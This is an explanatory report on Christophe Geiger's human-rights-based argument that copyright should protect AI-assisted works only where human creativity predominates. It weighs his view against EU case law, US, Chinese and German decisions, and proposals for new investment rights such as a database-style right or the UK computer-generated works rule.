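# Christophe Geiger on authorship and the legal protection of AI-generated works

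## Who is Christophe Geiger, and why does he start from human rights?

Christophe Geiger is a professor of law at Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome who works on copyright, especially what human rights law requires of it. According to his Luiss curriculum vitae, he has degrees in both French and German law and a doctorate from Montpellier, with a 2003 thesis on copyright and the public's right to information. He spent several years at the Max Planck Institute for intellectual property in Munich, ran the Centre for International Intellectual Property Studies in Strasbourg from 2008 to 2019, and joined Luiss in October 2021. In 2024 he founded a research centre there, the Innovation Law and Ethics Observatory, which he also directs. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *Visiting Professor* (2026), a profile from August 2026, lists him in both posts.

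Geiger holds that copyright exists for human creators. He would protect a text, picture or piece of music made with an AI system only if the system served as a tool and human creativity predominates in the result. He opposes new exclusive rights meant to reward investment in AI.

Copyright lets the author of a work forbid others to copy, publish or adapt it. In the EU, it lasts until seventy years after the author's death. It covers only original works. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats a work as original if it is its "author's own intellectual creation", meaning that the author made free and creative choices that show in the result. Authors also hold moral rights, chiefly to have their name on the work and to object to harmful treatment of it. Related rights are exclusive rights similar to copyright that belong to people and companies other than the author, such as record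 producers, and often reward an investment. Anything not covered by an exclusive right is in the public domain, and anyone may use it without permission or payment.

An AI-generated output is material that an AI system produced without a human making the creative choices in it. Stephen Thaler, an American developer, presented a clear example when he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture as the independent product of his own system. An AI-assisted output is material that a person made using the system as a tool, with that person's creative choices visible in it. Scholars dispute this distinction. Duque Lizarralde and Meinecke, in *Authorless AI-assisted productions*, argue that "AI-generated works", as some policy and legal texts define them, do not exist. If they are right, few real disputes will look like Thaler's, and most will depend on how much the person did. Either way,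 an output that earns neither copyright nor a related right goes straight into the public domain.

### From an open question to a position

At first, Geiger had no firm view on whether the law should protect AI outputs. In April 2022 he reviewed an article by Bernt Hugenholtz and João Pedro Quintais, two copyright scholars in Amsterdam, for Jotwell, an online journal in which academics recommend recent legal writing. Hugenholtz and Quintais had concluded that EU copyright doesn't protect output an AI system makes entirely by itself, but can protect output that reflects a person's creative choices. Geiger accepted this as an account of the law. He considered it an open question whether society should welcome the result, and he was uneasy about what would happen to later creators if copyright protected such works too freely.

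Two texts followed in 2024. Luiss' *Publications* list includes the chapter "When the Robots (try to) Take Over", which appeared in a Festschrift, a volume of essays honouring the intellectual property lawyer Reto Hilty. Geiger gave a fuller statement in *Elaborating a Human Rights-Friendly Copyright Framework for Generative AI* (Geiger 2024), which the journal IIC put online in June 2024. There he answered the question he had left open, basing his case on human rights. He argued that an output should get copyright only if human input predominates, and suggested that legislatures explicitly exclude raw AI output from copyright. He rejected rights for investors and proposed that AI companies pay authors for training on their works.

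Geiger has since focused mostly on that last proposal. On 13 November 2025 he gave a lecture in Munich, *Towards a statutory remuneration right for GenAI training for commercial purposes*, which deals with outputs in a few lines. He argued that the law should protect generative AI only as an instrument of the human creator, "not a substitute", and that there is no human rights protection for machines "or the ones operating machines". Both points were already in the 2024 article, so the lecture is evidence that he had kept his position but adds little to the reasons for it. *The Voss and Jensen Parliamentary Reports on Copyright and Generative AI* (Geiger, Bossi and Di Lazzaro, 2026) again concentrates on how to pay creators while leaving room for a European AI industry.

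### The argument from human rights

Geiger starts from human rights for two reasons. They rank above ordinary statutes and bind legislatures and courts, so anyone who designs copyright rules for a new technology has to respect them. They also provide a method, the open weighing of one right against another, which he values in a field "too often subject to influence from sectorial interests".

The provisions come from three main documents. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a treaty that makes much of the same content binding on the states that have ratified it. The Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

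| Provision | Content in plain words |
|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, Art. 27(1) | Everyone may take part in cultural life, enjoy the arts and share in scientific advancement |
| Universal Declaration, Art. 27(2) | Everyone has a right to protection of the moral and material interests in a scientific, literary or artistic production "of which he is the author" |
| Covenant, Art. 15(1)(a) to (c) | The same three interests as treaty rights: cultural life, the benefits of science, and the author's moral and material interests |
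| EU Charter, Art. 11 | Freedom of expression and information |
| EU Charter, Art. 13 | Freedom of the arts and of scientific research |
| EU Charter, Art. 17(2) | "Intellectual property shall be protected." |

Geiger argues that each of these provisions can justify copyright, which supports culture, helps people express themselves, protects authors, and is a form of property. The provisions all share what he calls an "anthropocentric approach", with the human author at the centre. Machines have none of these rights, and nobody acquires them by running a machine. Geiger says the wish to recover the cost of building an AI system can "under no circumstances" be based on fundamental rights. He concludes that whether the law should protect an output depends on how much a human creator was involved in making it.

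A person who operates an image generator still has freedom of expression, and has an author's interests too if they made the creative choices in the picture. Geiger's remark about operators can therefore only mean that owning or operating the system adds nothing to those rights. He also finds support for AI in the same human rights texts. Because artists and scientists can use AI, he argues that the rights to culture and science include a right to train it, subject to payment.

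Geiger has good authority for his claim that "author" means a human being. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors how states carry out the Covenant, interpreted Article 15(1)(c) in its *General Comment No. 17* (2006). Such comments do not bind states as a treaty does, but they carry weight. The Committee took the words "everyone", "he" and "author" as signs that the drafters had natural persons in mind, and it also counted groups and communities of people as authors. Companies may own intellectual property, but the Committee did not regard their entitlements as human rights. It read "production" as referring to "creations of the human mind". It also recalled that the drafters of the Universal Declaration cared greatly about moral interests, the lasting personal link between creators and what they create. It is hard to see what such a link would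 be for a machine. Farida Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, took the same view in a 2014 report that Geiger cites, and warned against presuming that corporate right holders speak for authors.

Yet the Committee separated the human right from copyright more sharply than Geiger does. It considered it "important not to equate" the two, and observed that intellectual property regimes "primarily protect business and corporate interests and investments". In its view, a state could satisfy the human right without anything like present-day copyright, for example through a one-time payment to the author or an exclusive right that ends well before the author's death. So a rule about who holds the human right does not automatically determine who may hold a copyright. The Committee also did not say how much a person must contribute to count as an author. The texts therefore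 support Geiger's call for a human author, but they do not by themselves establish that the human share must predominate.

### Article 17(2) and the property of companies

The EU provision that deals most directly with intellectual property is the least helpful to Geiger, because it is only five words long and doesn't mention authors. Strowel points out in *Copyright strengthened by the Court of Justice interpretation of Article 17(2)* that this provision was the first in a legally binding international instrument on fundamental rights to expressly recognise intellectual property.

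The official Explanations to the Charter further weaken a human-centred reading. They are not law, but the drafters intended them as a guide to interpretation. According to the text on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 17* page, intellectual property here includes patents, trade marks and "associated rights". The agency's French version uses *droits voisins*, the usual French term for related rights, which include a record producer's right. The Explanations also give Article 17 the same meaning as the property guarantee in the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights. That guarantee covers every "natural or legal person", which includes companies.

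The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the Convention, has taken those words literally. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Portugal* (2007), a case about a brewing company's trade mark, its Grand Chamber held that the guarantee extends to intellectual property. In *Intellectual Property Under The Charter*, Oliver and Stothers (2017) therefore see "no room" in European law for the UN Special Rapporteur's 2015 claim that intellectual property rights are not human rights. In *Shaping Intellectual Property Rights Through Human Rights Adjudication*, Geiger and Izyumenko (2020) reviewed more than ninety of the Court's intellectual property cases, including cases on the protection of right holders under the property clause.

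Geiger called Article 17(2) "a mysterious provision with an unclear scope" in the title of a 2009 article, and in the 2024 article he concedes that one could read it as covering beneficiaries other than the creator. But he argues that courts must interpret it in light of the social function of intellectual property and the international provisions, which put the human creator at the centre. On that reading, human creativity rather than investment triggers protection.

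This reading is strained as an account of what the Charter now means. According to the drafters' Explanations, Article 17(2) covers trade marks, which require no creativity. The Explanations refer to the European Convention for the article's meaning and do not mention the UN Covenant. Geiger is not alone in reading Article 17(2) together with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration. The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, cites them side by side in its preamble, but that does not settle what either means. Geiger has also called for a better text himself, which he would have less reason to do if he thought the present wording was sufficient. He studied some 200 national constitutions and found, according to the abstract on the website Infojustice, that most human rights instruments lack a well-considered clause on intellectual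 property. The title of a chapter he published in 2022 called for a revision of the Charter.

A narrower claim still holds despite the objection. Article 17(1) protects possessions that a person has lawfully acquired, and its guarantees extend to intellectual property "as appropriate". A company can rely on it to defend a right that legislation has already conferred. It is much harder to see how a company could use it to demand that the legislature create a right in AI-generated outputs, where none exists. This may be enough for Geiger's purposes, since an AI developer could then not claim that the Charter entitles it to such a right.

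### What a legislature may still decide

A parliament may protect AI-generated outputs even if nobody has a human right to that protection. Legislatures often create rights that no human right requires, as the British Parliament did in 1988 for "computer-generated works" without a human author. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights acknowledged that existing treaties let companies hold intellectual property, and did not suggest that this breached the Covenant. It also left states free to give authors more protection than the Covenant requires, as long as they do not unjustifiably limit other people's enjoyment of their own rights.

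In February 2021 Geiger reviewed for Jotwell an article by the legal scholar Martin Husovec on whether Article 17(2) has an "essence", a core that no legislature may touch. Husovec found no such core in the case law, only a stricter level of scrutiny, and thought that if one existed, it could belong only to creators as physical persons. Geiger welcomed this result because it means that a legislature may repeal an intellectual property right that has failed to deliver what its supporters promised. But if Article 17(2) is loose enough to allow that, it will not easily stop a legislature from adding new rights either.

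His answer relies on the social function of intellectual property, an idea he had worked out a decade earlier. In the abstract of *The Social Function of Intellectual Property Rights* (Geiger, 2013), he writes that every legal rule inherently has a social function, since lawmakers must always weigh the rights of individuals together with the rights of others and the interests of the community. He meant the idea to restrain what he saw as the expansion of intellectual property. The UN Committee had used the same language, calling intellectual property "a social product" with "a social function", and had told states not to favour authors' private interests unduly over the public's interest in access to their works. Applied to AI, this idea leads to the rule in the 2024 article that copyright should go only as far as it serves the public interest. An exclusive right in an output restricts everyone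 who might want to copy, adapt or build on it, and these people have rights to culture and expression that the machine lacks.

Courts have applied the social obligation of property, but in a different kind of case. One example that Geiger showed in Munich is the German Federal Constitutional Court's schoolbook decision of 1971. The court accepted that the public interest in access could take away an author's power to forbid a use, but refused to conclude that the use must also be free of charge. The decision limited a right that the author already had. Geiger also wants to use the social obligation to help decide who may have a right in the first place, and neither the German decision nor the UN Committee's comment goes that far.

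The social function can shift the burden of justification to whoever proposes the new right. The Committee advised states to consider human rights impact assessments before they adopt legislation protecting authors' interests, and again after it has been in force for a while. Geiger likewise wants independent assessments before any reform on AI outputs, and he noted in 2024 that studies of how such protection would affect creativity were lacking. A legislature that made such an assessment and found a clear public benefit would have answered much of his human rights objection. Human rights texts cannot settle whether it would find one, because that depends on how AI developers respond to incentives and what happens to human creators' markets.

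## How much human creativity does EU law require before an output is protected?

Geiger starts from EU law's two conditions for copyright. There must be a work, and it must be original. EU legislation doesn't define a work in general terms, and Hugenholtz and Quintais, in *Copyright and Artificial Creation*, trace how the Court of Justice filled that gap. The directives had set a standard of originality, the "author's own intellectual creation", for only a few kinds of material, mainly computer programs, databases and photographs. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about scanned newspaper articles, the Court extended that standard to works in general.

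No directive says that the author must be human either, but the Court's test is hard to apply to anyone else. In *Painer* (2011), a case about school portraits, the Court held that a photographer gives the picture a "personal touch" by making free and creative choices at several points. Advocate General Trstenjak, advising the Court, had concluded that the law protects only human creations, including those made with a technical aid such as a camera. Geiger similarly argues that creative choices require someone able to make conscious decisions, so copyright can't cover an output that an AI system makes entirely by itself.

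EU law requires little creativity from a human author. Hugenholtz and Quintais point out that in *Infopaq* the Court thought even an eleven-word extract might qualify. But hard work doesn't count towards protection, and in *Football Dataco* (2012) the Court disregarded the "significant labour and skill" that went into compiling football fixture lists.

### What the Court added in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the CJEU decided the joined cases *Mio* and *konektra*, about a dining table and a modular furniture system. According to its press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), national courts must judge furniture by the same standard as other works. Choices dictated by technical constraints don't count, nor do free choices that leave no imprint of the author's personality on the object. The author's intentions matter only if they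 are expressed in the object. The Court also ruled out any presumption of creativity. According to IPPT's summary, *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), a judge must "seek out and identify the creative choices" in the object's shape.

The *Călinescu* judgment of 19 March 2026 concerned a Romanian professor's reconstruction of an eighteenth-century Latin history by Prince Dimitrie Cantemir. The professor, Dan Slușanschi, had tried to stay as close as possible to what Cantemir meant. Diaconiță (2026), in *Originality in Thin Spaces*, reports that the Court again treated the reflection of the author's personality as both necessary and sufficient for originality. He reads the judgment as making the threshold "binary, not graded", so a work that meets it gets full protection even if its author had little creative freedom. In September 2026 the Court held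 that a social media post can be a work, and Managing IP's *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works* notes that it relied on established principles instead of devising special rules for online content. The Court would probably apply the same principles to AI outputs.

The Court of Justice has not yet had to decide how much human creativity an AI-generated output needs to be protected. Geiger noted in his 2022 Jotwell review that the Court had never analysed such an output, and that remains true. According to McDermott's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (2026), the first generative AI case to reach the Court is *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian dispute about the Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, deals with whether training and chatbot answers infringe existing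 rights, which is a separate issue from whether anyone can own copyright in the answers.

### Choices before and after the machine's work

Hugenholtz and Quintais divide the making of a work into three phases. In *conception*, a person plans the work, choosing its genre, style, technique and subject, and perhaps a plot or a melodic idea. In *execution*, the plan becomes a draft. In *redaction*, someone selects among the drafts and edits the result, for example by rewriting, cropping or correcting colours. An AI system takes over most of the execution, but people usually do the planning and finishing, and often go back and forth between the two. If their creative choices show in the final output, it can be a work.

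Choices in the last phase may be enough on their own. Hugenholtz and Quintais cite a French case about maps that a publisher had derived from unprotected satellite photographs, in which the Court of Cassation accepted copyright because of choices about colour, contrast and luminosity. They argue that an author probably needs only a general conception of the work, not a plan for every detail, since painters who drip paint on a canvas don't plan each splash. But they doubt that a text generator's continuation of a user's sentence is a work if the user makes no further choices.

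Geiger adopts this analysis and illustrates it with photography and the use of chance. Copyright has long accepted that a photographer presses the button but the camera takes the picture, often with automatic functions. Chance doesn't rule out authorship either, if the creator deliberately makes room for it. Geiger also discusses Marcel Duchamp, who bought a urinal and displayed it as art. There, Geiger writes, "it is the choice, not the making" that gives rise to copyright. Hugenholtz and Quintais are more cautious about this example. They describe as controversial the theory behind it, proposed by the Swiss scholar Max Kummer in 1968, that presenting an existing object as art turns it into a work.

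Geiger worries that people could circumvent the exclusion of AI-generated outputs "quite easily". Judges often find originality in productions with very little personal touch, so a user could add a small creative contribution to a machine-made picture and claim copyright in the whole. He had some reason to think so in 2024, since Hugenholtz and Quintais had read *Painer* as suggesting that even a combination of fairly obvious choices might be enough. *Mio* has made that reading harder to defend, because a judge has to find the creative choices in the object and can't simply infer them from the fact that the user had options.

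### The predominance test

Geiger hopes that courts will apply what this report calls the predominance test, protecting an output only if a person's creativity is "predominant in comparison to" the machine's contribution to the finished product. Anyone claiming copyright would have to show clearly that the machine was strictly a tool. When he later suggests that legislatures exclude raw AI output from protection, he describes the necessary human input as "determinant and predominant".

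His rule on proof is close to existing law. *Mio* already prevents courts from presuming creativity, and the Munich local court applied ordinary German principles to place the burden of proof on the claimant in a case about AI-generated logos, discussed below. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?*, a blog commentary on *Mio*, goes further, arguing that creators who used AI should have to reveal more about their creative process because instructions to a machine can produce something that merely looks original. Many EU countries, however, presume that the person named on a work is its author. Hugenholtz and Quintais warn that people could abuse this presumption by putting their own names on machine-made material.

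Weighing the human share against the machine's is a bigger departure. Under the Court's case law, a judge looks for free and creative choices in the object and doesn't compare them with anything else. Cohen Jehoram (2026), in *ECJ decision in the Călinescu case*, concludes that no court in the EU may apply a higher threshold. A predominance requirement would depart far from this, as the facts of *Călinescu* show. Most of what a reader finds in Slușanschi's edition is Cantemir's history, and Slușanschi did his best to keep it that way, but the edition could still be a work. Although Cantemir was human, the Court's test doesn't depend on whether the other material came from a person or a machine. If Geiger wants national courts to require predominance, either the Court or the EU legislature will have to change the law first.

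The test is also hard to reconcile with his own example. Duchamp contributed nothing to the shape of the urinal. If choosing it was enough for copyright, choosing one of four pictures from an image generator should be enough too, which is the kind of easy claim he wants to stop. He could reply that Duchamp's choice mattered more artistically than the manufacturing did, but judges would then have to assess artistic importance, which EU copyright law excludes from the originality test.

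A deeper difficulty is deciding what to weigh. Geiger believes that machines don't make creative choices. If so, their creative input is zero, any real human creativity outweighs it, and the test adds nothing to ordinary originality. For the test to make a difference, the comparison has to include everything the machine contributed to the look or sound of the result. But then many photographs could fail the test, because the camera renders most of what we see in them. Geiger doesn't say how he would measure the two shares. "Determinant" is the more workable of his two words, because a court can ask whether a person's choices determined what the output looks like without calculating whose contribution was larger.

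### One picture and 624 prompts

*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is a picture made with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts. The applicant for US registration argued that he had entered at least 624 prompts and then reworked the result. In September 2023 the US Copyright Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register the picture. The Office's general view, set out in guidance earlier that year, is that prompts resemble instructions to a commissioned artist, because the user says what to depict and the machine determines how. On that view, a user who enters hundreds of prompts is still only giving instructions.

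Two months later, the Beijing Internet Court took a very different approach in *Li v. Liu*. It gave the user of an image generator copyright in the picture because he had made "a certain degree of intellectual investment" in selecting and arranging prompts and settings. By that standard, 624 prompts and further editing would almost certainly suffice. Geiger calls the decision "extremely worrying" and an open door to copyright in AI-generated works. Yet Hugenholtz (2025), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, observes that the court seems to have applied the criteria of a study he led for the European Commission, the same study from which Geiger took the three phases. The decision that worries Geiger may therefore be close to a possible application of EU law as Geiger himself describes it.

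Hugenholtz thinks the US Copyright Office misunderstands how people work with these systems. He agrees that one simple prompt isn't enough. But when a user sees a draft, revises the prompt, rejects most of the results, edits one and adopts it, the gap between the instructions and the final picture gradually disappears. He would treat *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* the same way as a photograph or a traditional artwork. If someone has done little more than pick from a few drafts, he suggests "thin" copyright, which would forbid only identical or very similar copies.

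Effort doesn't count under EU law, so the fact that the applicant used 624 prompts wouldn't help him. A court would ask which features of the finished picture came from his creative decisions. Composition, figures and colours could qualify if he chose them before the machine produced them, and his reworking of the output would be the easiest to prove. A long record of prompts is ambiguous evidence, because it could come from someone steering towards a picture he had in mind or from someone who kept asking until the machine produced something he liked.

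Geiger cites the refusal as a contrast to *Li v. Liu* but doesn't apply his own test to the picture. Under it, the applicant would have to prove that his contribution outweighed that of Midjourney, which rendered the image. He would probably fail unless the later editing was extensive. Geiger and Hugenholtz thus agree about the single prompt and the fully autonomous machine. They disagree about serious users between those two cases, who are the most likely to go to court.

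### Protecting only the human parts

Another way to deal with a small human contribution is to protect only that contribution. The US Copyright Office did this in February 2023 with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with Midjourney illustrations. It registered the text and the selection and arrangement of text and images, but not the images themselves. Copyright in the book therefore didn't prevent anyone from reusing a single illustration, only from copying the story or the way the author had put it together.

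EU law could support a similar solution. The Court protects only those elements of an object that express the author's intellectual creation. Diaconiță likewise concludes from *Călinescu* that the editor of an old text gets copyright only in his own original contribution. This answers much of Geiger's worry about circumvention, because a user who retouches one corner of a machine-made landscape would hold copyright, at most, in the retouching.

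Part-by-part protection works best when the parts are easy to separate. In a single image developed through hundreds of prompts, nobody can separate the human choices from the machine's output. Diaconiță argues that a purely piecemeal analysis is incomplete, because originality may lie in the selection or the overall design. He also notes that outsiders can't tell which parts of a mixed production are human. Hugenholtz objects to the *Zarya* decision. He sees the author's influence in all the illustrations, and he considers it impossible for creators to list and disclaim the "AI-generated" parts of a picture they shaped throughout. Even so, part-by-part protection fits the Court's case law better than a predominance test would. Under any all-or-nothing rule, an author with a 45 per cent share would also lose protection for choices that are plainly original.

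### Decisions and legislation since Geiger's article

The European judgment closest to Geiger's test is a German local court's decision, AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026). The plaintiff had made three logos with a generative AI system, and an acquaintance put them on his own website. The court held that the creative elements in the prompts must "dominate" the output so much that the object as a whole counts as its author's own original creation.

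The court found that none of the logos qualified for protection. The plaintiff had written a two-line description for the first, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it. His prompt for the second, an envelope in front of a columned building, ran to 1,700 characters, but it contained mostly general wishes, such as a "modern, minimal" design, and left the colours partly to the machine. For the third, a handshake combined with a bell, he had picked one of four suggestions and then asked for changes, some of which only corrected errors. The court found that the machine's activity largely outweighed his creative influence. It also held that copyright doesn't reward investment, time or diligence, a view Geiger shares.

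The judgment supports him less than its wording suggests. It comes from a court of first instance, five weeks before *Călinescu*, and doesn't cite him. The court presented its standard as an application of the EU definition of a work rather than a stricter test. The plaintiff would probably have lost anyway, because the court found hardly any creative choices in his prompts. A Prague court had reached a similar result in 2023 over a picture of two parties signing a contract, where the single prompt was at best an unprotected idea. Neither case involved a user who had a strong claim to authorship but contributed less than the AI, which is the only kind of case that would show whether predominance makes a difference.

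Vilei (2026), in *Digital creativity and copyright law reform*, explains that Italy's Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025 amended Article 1 of the Italian Copyright Act to make human intellectual labour a condition of protection. Works made with AI tools can still qualify if they result from that labour. Vilei criticises the reform for leaving both the amount and the nature of the necessary contribution unclear. The reform confirms Geiger's starting point but doesn't adopt his threshold. Other member states are similarly vague. According to CADE's *Copyright and artificial intelligence*, which summarises a European Parliament research briefing of December 2025, they broadly agree that the human input must be "significant", which doesn't necessarily mean that it must be the larger contribution.

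In the United States, Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a picture as his machine's own work has failed. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that the law requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance", and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create* (2026) notes that the justices can still take up human authorship in a later case. The outcome fits Geiger's view of fully autonomous output, but it does not resolve *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, where the applicant claimed to have shaped the picture.

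Geiger had hoped that higher Chinese courts might not follow *Li v. Liu*, which he described as a low-level court's decision. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content be protected by copyright?* (2026) reports that the decision became a "typical case" for other courts to consult, and that later decisions, including one on appeal in Suzhou, accept that copyright can cover AI-generated images under certain conditions. Chinese courts still examine how complex and numerous the prompts were, how the user adjusted the settings and what the user did with the first results. One court rejected a claim because the plaintiff couldn't regenerate the images from the same prompts, which suggested to the court that chance, not the author, had shaped them. Geiger might welcome that result, but the court's reasoning is stricter than his, since he accepts chance that a creator deliberately includes.

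### Does the argument depend on machines being unable to create?

Geiger says that creative choices require a "mind", a "heart" or a "soul", and he quotes a 2022 remark by Paul Keller that image generators are, like all computers, "copying machines". He also quotes Pamela Samuelson and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that AI systems don't think or create as people do but use mathematics to make predictions. These remarks describe early generative systems and are a poor guide to what current models can produce. Even in 2024, Geiger acknowledged the dissenting view of Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman, who argue that without a scientific or philosophical consensus on what creativity is, the law shouldn't assume that only people have it.

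Geiger's conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. The human rights he relies on belong to people, however inventive the machine. The EU test also requires a work to reflect its author's personality, and Hugenholtz and Quintais note that the Court has repeatedly suggested that this author must be human. A machine that made creative choices would still not be an author on either ground. The predominance test would be easier to understand if machines made such choices, because there would be a creative contribution from the machine to weigh against the human one.

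Hugenholtz mentions that some AI systems can now help write the prompts, which leaves less room for human choices in the conception phase. If the systems also select and edit the drafts, the user may be able to claim very little of the resulting picture as their own creation, even if it is excellent.

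## Should the law create a new right for outputs that no human authored?

EU copyright law doesn't protect an output that has no human author, but a legislature could extend copyright to such outputs or create a separate right for them. Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman argued for extending copyright in a 2023 article that Geiger repeatedly cites. They think copyright would "motivate people upstream of the creative act to use and develop AI", which would give the public more works.

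This is the standard economic justification for copyright, applied to a new kind of producer. A song costs money to make and almost nothing to copy. A company has less reason to build a system that composes good music if competitors are free to sell the same songs the next day, or it may build the system but release the music only to customers who sign a contract. Listeners are worse off either way, and many of them may not care whether a person composed the song.

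Other proposals leave copyright unchanged. Bonadio and colleagues (2022) argue for some kind of sui generis right, an exclusive right designed for the purpose and separate from copyright, and cite the EU's database right as a precedent. Varytimidou (2023) wants a purely economic right that would encourage people to keep investing in AI even though nobody counts as the author of its output. Senftleben and Buijtelaar (2020), in *Robot Creativity*, use incentive theory to ask whether AI output deserves protection and, if so, how far the rights should extend. They also consider arguments against protection, such as the benefit of a richer public domain.

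Supporters of a new right can point out that the related rights of record producers, film producers and broadcasters already reward investment without requiring creativity. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a recording of birdsong gets similar protection in the UK to a recording of music. If a producer can get an exclusive right by recording birdsong, it isn't obvious why someone who runs a composing machine shouldn't get one too.

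### Do developers and users need the incentive?

Geiger replies that an AI system needs no encouragement. It produces whatever people ask for, as often as they ask, and never has to eat, sleep or look for inspiration. That is true, but it doesn't answer Abbott and Rothman, who want to encourage the people who build and use the system. That argument depends on whether those people would do noticeably less without an exclusive right in the output.

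There is little sign that a new right would increase investment in AI. The UK government doubts that there is a market failure to correct, because one more AI output costs so little to produce. It also observes that the United States and China attract more AI investment than the UK, although neither has a special rule for computer-generated works and the UK has had one since 1988. Investment depends on many other things, but the comparison does show that a large AI industry can grow without such a rule. OpenAI told the government that abolishing the UK rule wouldn't affect it, because it doesn't claim copyright in what its systems generate. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, adds in its *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* that developers can already rely on patents, trade secrets, unfair competition law and copyright in their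 software.

A right in outputs might not even go to the developer. The British government thinks that, under the British rule, the person who typed the prompt will usually own a general-purpose system's output. The developer then benefits only if customers will pay more for a system whose output they can own.

The incentive argument is more persuasive for expensive outputs. Someone might spend heavily on computing time to produce a feature film with AI, or to generate and test thousands of product designs. But the person directing such a project will often make enough creative choices to earn ordinary copyright, and existing related rights or design law may cover much of the rest. That leaves costly text and pictures made without meaningful human direction, which is a narrow basis for a new right covering every AI output.

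### Investors, creators and the length of protection

Geiger's main objection is that these proposals reward investors. He mocks what he calls an almost Pavlovian reflex: "I have invested, so I must benefit from an intellectual property right". The objection predates his work on generative AI. In *Intellectual Property and Investment Protection*, Geiger (2021) blamed the drift towards protecting investment for most of the current problems of intellectual property, and used AI output as his example. He rejected the view of intellectual property as a way to protect investment and called for the "progressive elimination" of the investment rationale. He conceded, however, that anyone who holds that view may quite logically conclude that the investor in an AI system should own its output even if no human took part in making it.

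Taken seriously, this argument would rule out a right in AI outputs, but it would also undermine the existing rights of record producers and broadcasters. A legislator who is content with those existing rights needs another reason to refuse one for AI outputs, and the most obvious is the lack of evidence that anyone needs the incentive it would provide.

The objection also doesn't apply to proposals that would give the right to creators. A French bill of September 2023 would have treated every author whose work was used in training as an author of the output. Many respondents to the British government's consultation wanted creators to share in rights or payments for computer-generated works. Geiger rejects the French bill. He considers it unworkable, because it would require naming thousands or even millions of authors for a single output, and likely to drive AI companies elsewhere.

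He also worries about layers of rights accumulating in the same object, which he calls a "legal hamburger," an image he borrows from the French scholars Gaudrat and Vivant. A musician who wants to sample a recording may already need permission from the composer, the performers and the record producer. A right in AI outputs would add another layer, often with an owner nobody can identify.

A further problem is that the length of copyright depends on when the author dies, and a machine doesn't die. Geiger concludes that a "copyright without author" would need a different term, which could be "very short" if the aim is only to let an investor recover costs. This is a good argument against simply extending copyright to these outputs, as Abbott and Rothman propose, but not against a brief related right. Some respondents to the British consultation suggested a term of two to ten years.

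### The database right

Geiger's main warning is the database right that Bonadio and colleagues use as a model. The EU created it in 1996 for people who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database. They can stop others from extracting or reusing all or a substantial part of those contents for fifteen years, even if the database shows no creativity. The EU hoped the right would lead to more European databases.

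The Commission has evaluated the right twice. Geiger relies on a summary by Mireille van Eechoud, an information law scholar. In 2005, she writes, the Commission found the economic effect "unproven" and saw a danger that the right would come very close to ownership of data as such. The database industry, which was strongest in the UK, didn't want the right repealed, and it stayed in force. In 2018 the Commission again found no proven economic benefit, and the right still wasn't repealed. Geiger concludes that it's almost impossible to repeal an intellectual property right once it exists, so legislators should be cautious about creating one.

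Neither evaluation proves that the right failed. The member states introduced it at roughly the same time, while the web was transforming the database business, so it's hard to know how many databases Europe would have produced without it. The evaluations better support Geiger's point about repeal. The Commission had no proof of a benefit in 2005 or 2018, but by then the right had beneficiaries who wanted to keep it.

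Databases are an imperfect analogy for AI outputs, but the difference mostly strengthens Geiger's argument. Databases can be expensive to compile and maintain, while most AI outputs are cheap to produce. If the Commission couldn't show that an exclusive right increased database production, supporters of a right in AI outputs have an even harder case to make.

A 2022 Commission study provides more direct evidence. Its researchers concluded from interviews, surveys and other research that no additional exclusive right was needed to encourage creative businesses to use AI tools, since businesses already used these tools widely. The researchers considered a new related right for AI outputs undesirable, and reported feedback that it might harm the traditional creative sectors. Geiger also cites Drexl and colleagues (2021) and Bulayenko and colleagues (2022), who likewise found no sufficient justification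 for a new right.

Widespread use without a right is strong evidence that adoption doesn't require one. It is weaker evidence on whether people would produce different or better things if they could own them. Surveys can't easily answer that, and creators who expect to compete with AI outputs have an interest in opposing protection for them. The study came out before most of the public had used a generative system. Adoption has since grown enormously without a new EU right, which makes the study's main finding more convincing, but nobody has measured what a right would add.

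### The British rule on computer-generated works

The UK has protected works without a human author for almost four decades, which makes it a partial test of such a right. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 applies to literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". The law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for such a work as its author, and protection lasts fifty years from creation.

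Parliament wanted to encourage investment. Lord Young, the minister responsible, called the bill the first copyright legislation anywhere that tried to deal specifically with artificial intelligence, and wanted people to invest in such systems "with confidence". The drafters also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems (early programs that applied specialist knowledge to a problem). These were expensive to produce in the 1980s. The UK government now thinks the database right probably covers some of this material, such as compilations of weather data, and that AI has made most other computer-generated works cheap to produce.

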